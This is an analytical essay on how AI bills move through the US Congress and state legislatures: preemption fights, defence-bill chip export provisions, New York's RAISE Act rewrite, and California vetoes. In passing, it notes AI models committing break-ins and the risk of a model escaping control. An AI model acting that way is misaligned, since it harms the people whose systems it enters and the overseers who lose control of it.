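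In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. A plain ban on state laws has little to do with the federal budget, so Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to pause its AI laws. This weakened the policy, since a state could keep its laws by giving up the money.

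Critics said the wording put far more broadband funding at risk than the new $500 million, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that the parliamentarian was reviewing the question. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said in a statement published by the committee that the commerce secretary could make states accept the deal or lose all their funding from the main broadband programme. The parliamentarian let a version of the condition stand, but Cruz still needed the votes.

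An amendment to remove the moratorium needed only a simple majority. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. Those four and all 47 Democrats made 51 votes. If Cruz won over Blackburn and nobody else changed sides, the vote would tie at 50 to 50 and the amendment would fail.

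Republican leaders also needed Blackburn's vote on the budget bill. They held 53 seats and could lose three votes if the vice-president broke the tie. PYMNTS reported that Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina had already voted against the bill on a procedural motion.

Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise at the end of June. It cut the pause from ten years to five and clarified the exemptions, according to R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the compromise. Cruz argued that states could still protect consumers and content creators, CFO Dive reported. But 17 Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and Cantwell said the new version would shield technology companies from lawsuits and state regulation.

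During the Senate's voting session, Blackburn withdrew from the compromise and proposed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether, MLex reported. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* describes the amended version gaining support until Blackburn left the deal. Once Cruz gave up, other supporters had no reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Cruz also voted to remove it, and a year later he was negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws.

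Reconciliation suits measures that raise or spend money, such as funding for a federal testing centre or a tax on AI companies. A rule requiring developers to test their models would probably fail the Byrd rule, because its effect on the budget is incidental. The majority party's least willing members, the parliamentarian's advice or a presidential veto can stop a provision. From January 2027 Democrats will have enough senators to use reconciliation without Republican votes, but they will still need Trump's signature.

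The earliest public sign that a bill may move through reconciliation is a budget resolution with instructions to the committee that handles the subject. A cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office matters more in reconciliation than elsewhere, because a provision with no estimated effect on the budget is vulnerable to the Byrd rule. The Senate parliamentarian's advice comes later and often reaches the public through senators and reporters.

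### Attaching a measure to the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of all sorts of bills try to get their text into it. Bills whose text is included this way are called hitchhikers.

The House and Senate armed services committees each write their own version. The Senate committee's leaders usually gather amendments that have already won agreement into a manager's amendment, which the Senate can adopt in one vote. Negotiators from both chambers then settle on a single text, often without a formal conference committee. They normally ask the chairs of other committees to approve provisions in those committees' areas. Members can vote for or against the final text but have little chance to change it.

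In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to use this route for preemption. He said House Republican leaders were seeking support for a ban on enforcing state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the ban a "poison pill", a provision that could keep the whole bill from passing.

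Negotiators left the provision on state AI laws out of the defence bill. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and a fight over the provision would have put those votes at risk. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, also told Quinlan that neither Majority Leader John Thune nor Speaker Mike Johnson had done much to promote it. Trump turned to an executive order on state AI laws that December.

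The GAIN AI Act, which had nearly the opposite set of supporters, failed in the same bill. It would have required American chipmakers to serve customers at home before exporting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it as a separate bill and then got it into the Senate's package of non-controversial amendments. The Senate passed the defence bill with that package by 77 to 20 in October 2025, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the result doesn't show how many supported the chip rule.

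The final defense bill did not include the GAIN AI Act. The White House reportedly opposed the provision after protests from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). No member of Congress had to vote publicly against the provision for it to be dropped. The House passed the final bill by 312 to 112, according to PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech*. The Senate passed it a week later by 77 to 20, the same margin as in October, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

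Preemption failed despite the president's support, and the president's opposition was probably enough to stop the chip rule. Both outcomes make sense when negotiators want a bill that nobody important will fight.

The 2025 act did include limits on American investment in certain technologies in China and other countries of concern. Five senators from each party welcomed the limits in statements published by the Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025). They included Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chair, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. So a provision that cost businesses money could pass when the chair responsible for it openly supported it. Scott's position mattered again a year later.

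### The chip provisions in late 2026

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill included three export bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, so both chambers had texts to negotiate over. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, endorsed the bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

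The bills nearly stalled along with the defence bill that carried them. Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on that bill the same week because of its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a text that the full House had passed with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

Lau and colleagues report that in November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased the pressure for stricter export controls. Scott first endorsed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker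 whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

Faisal described their terms as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
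- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Sponsors made concessions. The ban on chip sales had started at two years, and negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, also presented the act as writing Trump's existing restrictions into law. That gave the White House less reason to object, although the 30-day review would take away some of its power.

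As of 4 December, the three bills were not law. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, but both chambers would then have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. A defence bill is hard to veto, but Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

Inclusion in a manager's amendment is weaker evidence that a provision will become law than it looks, since the GAIN AI Act got that far and was not enacted. Approval from the chair of the committee responsible for the subject is better evidence, particularly when the other chamber has its own version. The released conference text is the best evidence short of a vote. The defense bill suits export controls, military uses of AI, government purchasing and studies, but its limits are not strict. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reports an attempt to add an exemption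 from competition law for AI. Such an exemption could matter for safety because rival companies that agree to slow down may risk an antitrust case.

### Taking a bill through regular order

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in one markup. Saxena reported that eleven had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor by 17 September, and these ten were probably among them. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, thanked colleagues in both parties, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).

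House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* shows little conflict in the committee. Members replaced the text of eight of the ten bills, and Democrats, the minority party, offered five of those replacements. Only two amendments failed on a recorded vote, both to a bill on AI education. Other bills covered federal data, the AI workforce, measuring data centres' energy use and reporting flaws in AI systems.

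Such bills got out of committee easily, partly because they mostly concerned research, training and standards, which the Science Committee handles. They still needed floor time from majority leaders. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* on 18 September that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the midterms.

Leaders did find time for one related bill that week. The Associated Press reported that on 16 September the House passed a measure requiring state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on AI's electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Voters notice their electricity bills, and opponents can easily accept a bill that only requires regulators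 to consider a change.

Any kind of bill can move through regular order, including large frontier AI bills that don't fit any other route, but committee chairs, House leaders and a Senate minority can each stop a bill there. House committees normally have to announce a markup at least three days ahead, so the notice is an early public sign that a bill is moving. A cost estimate usually comes after a committee reports a bill, and often only confirms that progress. At that stage, a House Rules Committee meeting on the bill or a cloture motion in the Senate is a better sign.

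### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the draft's terms.

The draft's main safety duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Independent organisations, licensed through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would check compliance twice a year. Developers would have 15 days to report a safety incident and 24 hours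 to report an imminent risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

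*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, but still calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action. NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the effort but objected to the audits and data-sharing rules. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

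Seven weeks later the same six members introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). A summary by BillTrack50 suggests the terms had shifted in the safety groups' favor. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would preempt new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave states free to protect consumers and children.

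Sponsors make changes like splitting off one part of a huge draft when they want a bill to pass, but this split did not lead to quick action. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

### The Senate draft

By September 2026 Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were close to proposing a separate bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Senators who want industry support may give a company something close to a veto over a bill.

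The draft included a duty of care, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, citing a Reuters report, said negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

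Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the senators' unpublished text. But Cruz had cancelled a Commerce Committee markup before the August recess, saying that child safety legislation should come first, and in September he would say only that the committee might hold one. When the bipartisan talks stalled later that month, nobody had published a bill or scheduled a markup.

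### Preemption as the price of federal safety rules

The Senate draft and the Great American AI Act offer similar bargains. AI companies would accept federal safety duties, and in return states would lose some power to regulate them. Supporters of strict rules need the bargain because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and many Republicans have wanted a single national standard more than safety rules.

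The terms have changed a great deal since 2025.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | AI regulation in states that take the broadband money, for five years, with exemptions | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Risk plans, audits and incident reports |
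| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Risk plans, audits and emergency powers to suspend models |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | Duty of care and power to block some models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some AI laws, including California's frontier law | Outside evaluation, with court orders to block models |

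One argument for the bargain is that a federal law would cover developers everywhere and could give national agencies the power to stop a dangerous release. Companies would also face one set of audits instead of several. Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" when he endorsed preemption in 2025. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could run transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules better than the states. A time limit on preemption would also give states their power back if Congress did nothing more.

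Opponents think Congress would be sidelining the states, the level of government that has passed frontier safety laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the Great American AI Act would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". If Congress passed weak rules and took years to revise them, states could not respond to new dangers in the meantime.

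Their disagreement depends partly on what the states would do without a federal law. If most would copy California's law and go no further, replacing state laws with a federal version that has real audits gives up little. But if several would soon pass much stronger laws, preemption would block those too, and comparing the federal bill only with today's laws would greatly understate the loss.

A bill's dates can also leave a gap between preemption and the start of federal audits. Under the Great American AI Act, both CAISI's authority and the preemption of state laws on AI development would end three years after enactment. If CAISI needed 18 months to license auditors, developers would face federal audits for only half the time that state laws were preempted. A bill could avoid this gap by starting preemption only once the audits begin.

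It is also hard to separate building a model from using it. According to Broadband Breakfast (2026), the draft would leave use to the states but take away their power over how companies build AI systems. A state law requiring chatbot companies to train their models not to encourage self-harm would protect users by regulating development, and a court would have to decide whether it survives preemption. Safety groups told Roll Call that the preemption would reach further than its wording suggests.

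Anthropic's draft shows how the bargain can fail to satisfy the people it is meant to win over. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company circulated the draft privately to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said this could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under current law. Anthropic replied that it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

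Supporters of a federal AI bill may now have to give up less state power to pass it. While Republicans held 53 Senate seats, even a united majority needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster. From January, 56 Democrats will need only four Republicans, and all three serious frontier bills of early December would leave stronger state laws in place. But Trump, who has repeatedly asked for preemption, will still have the veto. Supporters who refuse to give up any state power would have to get him to sign a bill without preemption or find two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

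## Reading a state bill up to the governor's decision

State AI bills become law more often than federal ones mainly because fewer people can block them. A sponsor whose party holds both chambers and the governorship needs only the support of a few committee chairs, a simple majority in each chamber and the governor, and the minority party can usually do little to stop the bill.

Most state bills fail, and they tend to fail early. When a little over half of the legislatures had finished their 2025 sessions, MultiState found that 54 of 65 bills on insurers' use of AI had failed to leave their first chamber. Of 51 bills on software that sets rents, only five had left their first chamber, and one had reached a governor. Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed it out of concern that it would also outlaw legitimate pricing software. Polis is a Democrat, and his party held the majority in both chambers.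 One-party control helps a bill reach the governor, but the governor may still disagree with the party's legislators.

### Deadlines and fiscal committees

A bill with enough votes can still run out of time. In California, a bill introduced in the first year of a two-year session fails unless it passes its first chamber by 31 January of the second year. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, on independent assessment of AI systems, met that deadline by four days. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813*, McNerney introduced the bill on 21 February 2025, and it cleared its last Senate committee eleven months later by 5 votes to 2. The Senate passed it 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026.

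Bills that would cost the state money also have to get through a fiscal committee. California's two appropriations committees put most bills above a fairly low cost threshold on a "suspense file", then decide on hundreds of them in one quick hearing. A committee can hold a bill there without explaining whether the cost or the content was the problem, which makes it a convenient place to stop a bill that legislators don't want to oppose openly. Many AI safety bills can end up on the suspense file because they would create a new office, registry or reporting system.

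Deadlines also force decisions. California legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026, the last day of their session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then had 30 days to sign or veto them, and any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature. He received 1,160 bills that year, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026).

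New York's governor gets much more time. The legislature normally finishes its work in June but can wait months before formally sending a bill to the governor, so decisions on major bills often come in December. During those months, the governor's office, companies and sponsors can renegotiate a bill that both chambers have already passed.

### How often governors veto AI bills

The available counts of AI vetoes come mostly from California and cover few bills.

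| Bills that reached Newsom | Number | Vetoed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 2024 | about 1,200 | about 190 | nearly 16% |
| Privacy and AI, 2025 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| AI only, autumn 2025 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| AI bills backed by unions, 2026 | 9 | 2 | 22% |

The figure for all subjects comes from CalMatters, and the figure for privacy and AI comes from Botero's *California 2025 legislative wrap up*. The third row adds California's frontier law to the eight signatures and three vetoes in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), the source for the last row, followed bills that unions had chosen as priorities, so that row may not represent AI bills in general.

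All three AI rates are above Newsom's usual rate, but this is weak evidence that he was harder on AI bills. Treating Botero's 16 bills as a sample gives a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 56 per cent for the veto rate, which includes Newsom's usual 16 per cent. In addition, many of the other bills a governor receives are technical changes that nobody opposes, which probably lowers the usual rate.

About one in four is still a reasonable first guess for the chance that Newsom would veto an AI bill, but his successor takes over in January 2027 and may judge such bills differently. California bills also fail in the legislature. Botero counted at least 33 privacy and AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 17 stopped or waited in the legislature and 16 reached the governor.

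A veto rate also misses much of a governor's influence, because it counts a bill as a success even if the governor agreed to sign it only after a rewrite.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. It required developers of the largest AI models to write and publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The first version also required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and had been removed by the time the governor signed the bill.

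Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She first offered to replace the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, California's frontier law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). For a while she treated this as her best offer, but the legislators would not accept it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the eventual changes to industry pressure on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other.

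The 0-to-10 strictness scale used earlier for the pivotal senator helps explain why there was room for a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that New York had no frontier rules (0), the bill stood at 7 and the governor preferred 3. She would veto the bill, because 7 is four points from her preference and 0 is only three. But she would prefer any law below 6 to having none. The sponsors would prefer any law above 0 to a veto, so both sides would gain from any deal between 0 and 6. A bill can therefore be enactable even when the governor would veto it as written.

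New York makes such deals through chapter amendments. The governor has to sign or veto an ordinary bill as the legislature passed it. If she wants changes after the session, legislative leaders can promise to pass a second bill that amends the first. She then signs the original, which becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and records the agreement in an approval memo. The legislature passes the amending bill in the new year, and she signs that too.

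For the RAISE Act, the steps were:

1. On 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the text from June. Her memo listed the agreed changes and then said, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).
2. On 6 January 2026, legislators introduced the amending bill.
3. On 11 March it passed the second chamber, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
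4. On 27 March Hochul signed it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A court would not normally enforce the promise. If the legislature had failed to pass the second bill, the June text would have remained law. But the same leaders need the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills every year, so they have a strong reason to keep it.

Anyone who read only the statute in January 2026 would have misunderstood the rules. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned that the text "as literally enacted" still had the old thresholds, and analysed the agreed version instead. Trackers can also count this one proposal as two laws, one in each year.

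| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Those who had spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm that counts as severe | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
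| Safety document | Written and published protocol | Published framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

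The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The amended law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not directly forbid a release that goes badly wrong. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from 2 per cent of that revenue to 0.2 per cent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new cap.

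The revenue test also changes who has to comply. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have had all the duties under the June text, but would be exempt from most of them under the amended law.

The sponsors kept or gained some provisions that Hochul's first offer lacked. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The financial regulator, which already supervises New York's banks and insurers, also received broad power to write rules, so it can add detail without another vote in the legislature. Davis Polk notes that the regulator can accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's.

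On the invented scale, the result was closer to 3 than to 7, but it was still a binding frontier law, and a veto would have left the state without one.

### What Newsom signed and vetoed in September 2026

Newsom signed two AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. SB 813 creates a system for the state to recognise "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported. Both bills moved slowly. AB 1405 was already in its second chamber when the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed it for a July 2025 hearing, fourteen months before it became law.

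Neither law requires much of AI developers. The SB 813 system is voluntary, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), and AB 1405 mainly regulates the auditors. The office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

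Newsom had his own reasons to like SB 813. After vetoing the stricter frontier AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, he commissioned an expert report that favoured outside evaluation of models, and McNerney presented SB 813 as carrying out that recommendation. The timing probably helped too. AI companies were disclosing break-ins by their models that same month, and Newsom said the technology's risks "demand sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

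The next day Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One of them, SB 1119, shows how a vetoed idea can come back. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. In his veto message, he called the bill too broad because it might amount to a ban on children using chatbots, and he promised to work with legislators on the subject in 2026 (DLA Piper 2025). SB 1119 instead requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside safety audits. WilmerHale notes that it also lets a harmed child sue, but a company can comply and still offer the product.

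On 30 September, his last day to act, Newsom vetoed two AI bills that unions had wanted, alongside the 13 he signed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the vetoed SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. The other vetoed bill, AB 2575, addressed protection for clinicians who override an AI recommendation and who is responsible when they follow one. Newsom signed two other health bills, AB 1979 and SB 503. The governor's press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes new laws that let clinicians use their own judgement and require developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps against bias.

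These governors object most often that a bill is too broad. Newsom also vetoed a ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling the "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Polis made a similar complaint about the rent bill, as did Hochul about the RAISE bill. The signed safety bills mostly set up procedures or required precautions, and left companies free to sell the product.

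This doesn't explain every decision. Newsom signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely only on automated systems when they discipline or fire workers. SB 903 also kept a human in charge of the final judgement. One possible explanation is that the two signed health bills already covered part of the subject, and the vetoed ones would have added firmer limits and new questions of liability.

Politics may also explain some of it. Johnson reports that Newsom was expected to run for president and that union leaders had said their support would depend on nine AI bills. He signed seven, including SB 947, although he had vetoed McNerney's earlier version, SB 7, the year before. A change in his political needs may have influenced him as much as any change in the bill's text.

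### Signs to watch at each stage

The signs below are rough guides, and no study has measured how well they predict a governor's decision. Most of them have already led someone to misjudge an AI bill.

| Stage | Sign | What it usually means | Case that misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | A committee, often appropriations, holds the bill | The bill is finished for that year | SB 813 cleared its last Senate committee after eleven months and became law |
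| Floor | Business groups still oppose it | A veto or a rewrite is more likely | Newsom signed SB 813 and SB 947 |
| Floor | A large AI company drops its opposition | A signature is more likely | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| Governor | The governor's party passed it | A signature is likely | Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and SB 903 |
| Governor | The governor's office asks for amendments | The governor wants to sign some version | Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but not the text that will take effect |
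| Governor | No decision until the last day | The governor has doubts | Newsom signed SB 947 on deadline day |
| Governor | The governor praises the bill in public | A signature is very likely | No clear case |

Committee analyses list who supports and opposes a bill, so opposition from business groups is easy to find. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 shows AI safety groups in favour and technology trade associations against. The list doesn't show how hard each group is lobbying. A trade association may register its opposition to a voluntary scheme but lobby hard only against a bill that would cost its members money. California's Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, so the Chamber's defeat on that bill is better evidence that business opposition can fail.

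A company's change of position means more if the company was one of the bill's main opponents. Anthropic viewed SB 1047 more favorably after legislators amended it, but other large developers still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it, as The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* reported. A year later, several developers supported SB 53. Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom had hinted at his support the week before he signed it, The Hill reported. By then the outcome was not hard to guess, and a hint that late is of little use to anyone still trying to change the bill.

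Requests for amendments come earlier and show more about what the governor would accept. A governor who has decided on a veto has little reason to spend months negotiating definitions. The size of the request matters less than it seems, since Hochul asked for a complete rewrite and still signed. It is more useful to check whether the two sides are exchanging drafts and whether the changes would leave any of the bill's main duties in place.

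The governor's veto message is the best guide to what might pass next. A sponsor can narrow a bill that the governor considers too broad, but has little to negotiate if the governor objects to the whole idea. Assemblymember Ash Kalra, a San Jose Democrat, answered Newsom's concerns about a bill on foreign labour contractors by limiting it to farmworkers. Newsom signed the new version, which Kalra told LAist had taken seven years.

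## Checking what remains of a bill once it is law

A bill that a governor signs into law may still change very little. Legislators can remove its main duties before passing it or postpone them afterwards, and officials can decline to enforce what is left. These laws all count as successes in an enactment rate.

Passing a law can also be position-taking. Sponsors get most of their credit at the signing, and few voters will check three years later whether anyone has paid a fine. In 2025 New Jersey adopted a resolution urging generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers. The resolution doesn't require companies to do anything, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists it among that year's enacted AI legislation.

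### A checklist for a law's force

A reader can learn most of what matters about a law's force by asking seven questions of the final text:

- Who has to comply? A definition or size threshold can let most companies out, as the revenue test in New York's amended RAISE Act does.
- What must they do? Preventing a harm is usually more demanding than publishing a document about it.
- When do the duties start? A late start gives companies time to prepare, and opponents time to change the law.
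- Who enforces it? If only the attorney general can act, one official can leave the law unused. A private right of action avoids this by letting people who are harmed sue.
- What is the penalty? A large fine matters less if the law has a "cure period", in which a company can escape the fine by fixing the violation.
- How much money comes with it? The budget shows how much enforcement legislators planned to pay for.
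- Which exemptions apply? They often come near the end of the text. Some are "safe harbours", which protect companies that follow a named standard.

### What Texas removed before passage

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act lost most of its duties on private companies before it passed. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version, HB 1709, in December 2024 and replaced it with the narrower HB 149 in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

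The first draft resembled Colorado's 2024 law. Companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The final law forbids developing or deploying AI only with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or for a few other purposes such as encouraging people to harm themselves. The draft would also have required companies that used high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact and tell consumers about the AI. The final law drops the impact assessments and places the duty to tell consumers mainly on state agencies and health care providers.

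Suppose an employer's hiring software unintentionally rejects twice as many women as equally qualified men. Under the draft, the attorney general could have asked whether the developer and the employer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, the difference in outcomes is not enough by itself to prove intent.

The final law also has a safe harbour. According to Cato, Texas will not prosecute a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, as long as the company's risk management substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law creates a "regulatory sandbox" too, in which companies can test AI products with some rules relaxed.

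Under the law, the attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix, and the limits on the state's own use of AI remain. But the law does much less than the first draft to make companies look for harm they didn't intend.

### What Colorado removed after passage

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 became law with its main duties intact but later lost them. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state senate, introduced it on 10 April 2024, and it passed four weeks later. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May but wrote to legislators about his reservations, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Earlier that month, he had said he felt comfortable with the bill because its duties would not start until February 2026, which left time to improve it. The late start probably helped prevent a veto, but it also gave the law's opponents more than 20 months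 to change it.

Some consumer advocates already thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised its "very weak enforcement provisions" and broad small-business exemption, but said it was as good as he could hope for.

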